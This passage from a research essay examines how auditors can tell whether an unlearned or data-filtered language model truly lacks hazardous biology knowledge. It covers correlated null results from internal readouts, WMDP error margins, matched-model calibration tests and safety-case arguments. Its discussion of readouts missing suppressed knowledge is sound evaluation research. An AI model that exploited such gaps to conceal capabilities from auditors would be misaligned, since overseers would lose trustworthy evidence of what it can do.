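An auditor with null results from the logit lens, a linear probe and a generative probe might be tempted to multiply the three ratios. This would be correct only if the readouts failed independently, but all three use the same hidden states. For two null results, $N_1$ and $N_2$, the combined ratio is

$$\frac{P(N_1\,|\,\text{absent})}{P(N_1\,|\,\text{suppressed})}\times\frac{P(N_2\,|\,N_1,\text{absent})}{P(N_2\,|\,N_1,\text{suppressed})}$$

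The second factor applies only to models on which the first readout has found nothing. If noise in the hidden states made the first readout fail, the second will probably fail too, and its factor will be close to 1.

Suppose that half of the models that suppress the knowledge mask it from every readout, and that every readout succeeds on the other half. The likelihood ratio for ignorance over suppression is then at most 1/0.5 = 2, whether there is one null result or ten. An auditor who multiplied ten ratios of 1.9 as if they were independent would get about 600. Starting from even odds, the auditor would report a 99.8% probability of ignorance when the evidence supports at most 67%.

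The same applies to 32 logit lens readings from neighbouring layers, which amount to far fewer than 32 independent tests. A second test adds more evidence when it would fail for a different reason than the first. Prompts in the style of the removed documents can elicit facts that short questions miss. A search of the MLP vectors doesn't depend on prompts, and relearning speed doesn't depend on finding the right direction in the hidden states. These tests can still share weaknesses, but one layer of noise is less likely to make them all fail.

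### What a score at chance leaves open

Sampling error limits a null result even if the readout works perfectly. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats a benchmark's questions as a random sample from a much larger set of possible questions. For a score $s$ on $n$ independent questions, each marked right or wrong, the standard error is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{s(1-s)}{n}}$$

and the 95% margin is 1.96 times as large. A score of 25% on WMDP's 1,273 biology questions has a standard error of 1.2 points and a margin of about 2.4 points.

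If a model knows a share $k$ of the answers and guesses the rest at random, its expected score is

$$s = k + \frac{1-k}{4}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad k = \frac{s-0.25}{0.75}$$

A score of exactly 25% has a 95% interval that reaches 27.4%, so it is compatible with the model knowing up to about 3% of the answers, or some 40 questions. A linear probe's result is less precise because training the probe uses half of the questions. With the remaining 637, the margin of error is 3.4 points, and the model could know up to 4.5% of the answers. Lowering that limit to 1% would take about 12,800 test questions.

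Free-text answers allow a much tighter limit because random guesses are almost never right. If a generative probe wrote no correct answers to 1,273 questions, the 95% limit would be about four questions. But the limit would apply only to answers the probe could write, and a model may be able to select a correct answer that it can't produce.

The margin of error is wider when questions are related. Miller's example is DROP, a reading test that asks several questions about each passage. For one set of results, accounting for the shared passages tripled the standard error. WMDP's biology questions draw on research papers, so some of them probably overlap too. If this doubled the standard error, a model that scored 25% could know up to about 80 answers instead of 40.

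*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that typical evaluations of language models report standard errors 40% to 60% too small. Correcting for this would put the limit at about 70 to 100 questions. WMDP may need a smaller correction, because comparing four logits involves less randomness than many evaluations do.

### A better baseline than chance

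The RMU model shows why a precise comparison with chance accuracy, 25%, can still mislead. Łucki and colleagues measured 31.8% at its best logit lens layer, which is 5.6 standard errors above chance. Taken at face value, that score means the model contains the answers to about 9% of the questions, or 115. Choosing the best of 32 layers could account for at most about 2.5 of the 6.8 points above chance. It can't explain the whole excess, because the model's own output, which involves no choice of layer, scored 29.9%.

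Multiple-choice shortcuts could easily explain the RMU model's remaining accuracy. O'Brien and colleagues' most strictly filtered model, which should know very little of the material, scored 35.4% on 868 of the biology questions and 49.1% on the other 405, or about 40% overall. The RMU model's 31.8% is about eight points lower, which is another sign that unlearning damaged its processing of the questions. The exact gap is uncertain because the models differ in architecture and training data.

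Miller makes the general point that a benchmark score usually means little except in relation to other models' scores. A comparison is also more precise when both models answer the same questions, since they tend to find the same ones hard. If their scores across questions have a correlation $\rho$, the standard error of the difference is

$$\text{SE}_{A-B} = \sqrt{\text{SE}_A^2 + \text{SE}_B^2 - 2\rho\,\text{SE}_A\,\text{SE}_B}$$

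For two models that both score 40% on 1,273 questions, the margin is 3.8 points if $\rho$ is 0 and 2.7 points if it is 0.5. Both are wider than the 2.4 points for a comparison with chance, because the reference model's score also has sampling error. But comparing with the reference model removes a bias of about 15 points, the gap between 25% and what an ignorant model can score. It also removes most of the effect of choosing a layer, if the auditor reports the best layer for both models.

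A small or noisy test will often miss a real difference, so finding no significant difference from the reference model doesn't show that the two models are equivalent. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* therefore sets equivalence bounds in advance. An auditor might accept a gap of up to three points and claim equivalence only if the whole 90% interval for the difference lies within three points of zero. With a correlation of 0.5, the interval extends about 2.3 points either way, so the measured gap would have to be below 0.7 points.

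### A calibrating test on matched models

Researchers could measure the missing error rate by running the same readouts on five matched models, keeping the questions, layers and probe training labels fixed.

| Model | State of the knowledge | Reading from a sound readout | Meaning of a different reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | Held and expressed | Well above the filtered twin | If no higher, the readout is too weak for its null results to count |
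| Unfiltered, then unlearned | Suppressed, if other methods recover it | Well above the filtered twin | If no higher, the result is a false null |
| Filtered twin | Largely absent | Serves as the baseline | If above chance, the cause is shortcuts, inference or missed documents |
| Filtered twin, later taught the material | Held, but learned late | Well above the untaught twin | If no higher, the readout depends on how or when the model learned |
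| Random weights | None | Chance | If higher, the labels or prompts give away answers |

The unlearned model is the most important of the five, because researchers use it to estimate the probability of a null result when knowledge is suppressed. They need independent evidence that the model still has the knowledge, such as rapid recovery after training on unrelated text. Otherwise, they can't tell whether a low reading is a false null or a correct one.

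A probe trained on the unfiltered model might fail on the filtered twin only because the two models encode biology in different directions. This explanation becomes unlikely if the probe starts working once the twin has learned the facts. Teaching a model hazardous material defeats the purpose of the filter, so a harmless subject such as medicine would be a better choice for this part of the test.

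O'Brien and colleagues' public collection could supply most of the other models. It also includes models with circuit breaking, which trains small additions to the weights at six layers. These additions turn the hidden states on hazardous text at right angles to their original directions and leave those on harmless text mostly unchanged. Some of the released models combine circuit breaking with filtering, and these would be a useful extra control. Filtered models have little hazardous knowledge to begin with, so a lower reading in the combined model than in its filtered-only twin would show how much circuit breaking itself disturbs the readout.

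A good readout should also respond to partial knowledge. Lee, Kim and Jo tested activation patching on models that had trained on different shares of the forget set:

| Share of the forget set left out of training | Erasure score, 1 billion parameters | Erasure score, 8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.002 | 0.000 |
| 10% | 0.153 | 0.101 |
| 50% | 0.496 | 0.455 |
| 100% | 1.000 | 1.000 |

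The score rises roughly in line with the share of material left out, so it could help detect a filter that removed only some of it. Researchers could run a similar check on hazardous biology with O'Brien and colleagues' filters, which vary in strength.

Testing a readout on one set of five models would show whether it can work, but wouldn't establish a likelihood ratio. If a readout found the knowledge in all of 30 suppressed models, the 95% upper limit on its miss rate would be 9.5%, which supports a ratio of about 10. Supporting a ratio of 19 would take 59 such models with no misses. The models would also have to cover many unlearning methods, since a readout that finds the knowledge in 59 refusal-trained models may still miss it in models trained with RMU.

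### Three views on what establishes ignorance

Some researchers treat internal null results as confirmation that knowledge is gone. Li, Chandrasekaran and Yu use the logit lens this way, and Peleg and colleagues suggest that scattered difference vectors should raise confidence that unlearning did more than suppress knowledge. The reasoning is that the last layers can't be suppressing an answer that never appears in the hidden states. This argument is sound for suppression near the output, but not for edits to early layers like RMU's.

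The opposite view is that a null result describes only the readout. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* supports this view by recovering content from an RMU model in which linear probes had detected none. If the view held without exception, a null result would not support a claim of ignorance even when the readout had detected every known case of suppression. The paper doesn't go that far, since it uses the failure of probes as part of its evidence that its own method, PARS, achieves "genuine erasure". The first two views therefore differ mainly over which readouts to trust, and the calibrating test could settle much of that disagreement.

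A third view is that evidence of ignorance comes from training records and slow relearning. This fits well with the literature on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system's risk is acceptable. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes an inability argument, that a system can't do something even without safeguards, from a control argument, that safeguards stop it. Suppressed knowledge supports only a control argument, because an inability argument depends on the knowledge being absent.

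This distinction matters most for models with public weights. *Safety Cases* (2024) lists unlearning as an example of control, and its control arguments require the developer to keep the weights secure, which a developer who publishes them can't do. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) gives both the claim that a system can't cause serious harm however anyone modifies it and the claim that training makes it refuse as examples of the same "intrinsic" argument, although evidence of refusal doesn't support the first claim.

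Most inability arguments rely on tests of what a model can do, but *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (2024) notes that they could instead rely on knowledge of how developers built it. Its example is GPT-2, whose architecture and training data are enough to show that it can't process audio. Records of data filtering provide a weaker argument of this kind, because a filtered language model can still read about biology and reason from what it reads, whereas GPT-2 has no way to receive sound.

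The filter may also miss documents. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) reports that one filter, apparently O'Brien and colleagues' blocklist, caught 98% of the target documents, but that only 44% of what it removed was on target. At those rates, the blocklist would have missed about 300,000 target documents while removing about 35 million documents in the main phase. The true number missed is probably much lower, because hazardous documents are rarer on the web than in the test data, but it is unlikely to be zero. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that researchers don't yet fully understand how the content of training data leads to capabilities. It also finds that filtering seems to work better for broad domains of knowledge than for narrow behaviours, which is encouraging for a subject like biology.

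Relearning tests have some of the same support. *Safety Cases* recommends quick fine-tuning as a check for hidden capabilities, and judged in 2024 that methods for reading a model's internals weren't precise enough to justify safety. The useful measure is speed compared with a reference model. Dorna and colleagues use

$$r = \frac{\text{gain of the reference model}}{\text{gain of the unlearned model}}$$

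after the same training on the forget set. A value of 0.5 means that the unlearned model gained twice as much as a model learning the facts for the first time. Scored by word overlap with the correct answers, unlearned models averaged 0.48 when Dorna and colleagues capped $r$ at 1. Relearning speed has its own weakness, as the work of Rosati and colleagues and *DETER* shows, because a model can be hard to teach for reasons unrelated to what it knows.

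For filtered models, the third view currently has the strongest support. The records justify favourable starting odds of ignorance, and O'Brien and colleagues found a more than tenfold difference in resistance to relearning, while nobody has measured how often readouts miss suppressed hazardous knowledge. But the records mainly show what the model was trained on. A calibrated readout would be valuable for finding out what it has inferred, which the records can't show. For unlearned models, the records are evidence against ignorance, so a claim of ignorance has to rest on relearning tests and readouts.

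A safety case that uses a null result must also claim that the readout would have found the knowledge if it were there. That claim rests on the four premises about prompts, location, form and masking. If the premises are independent and each is 90% likely to hold, the probability that all four hold is 66%. To raise that to 95%, each premise must be nearly 99% likely to hold. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) met the same difficulty in part of an argument about cyberattacks, where each of seven components needed 99.3% confidence to give 95% overall. They suggest that making several different arguments for the same claim might help. For a filtered model, these arguments could draw on the filtering records, relearning speed and a calibrated readout.
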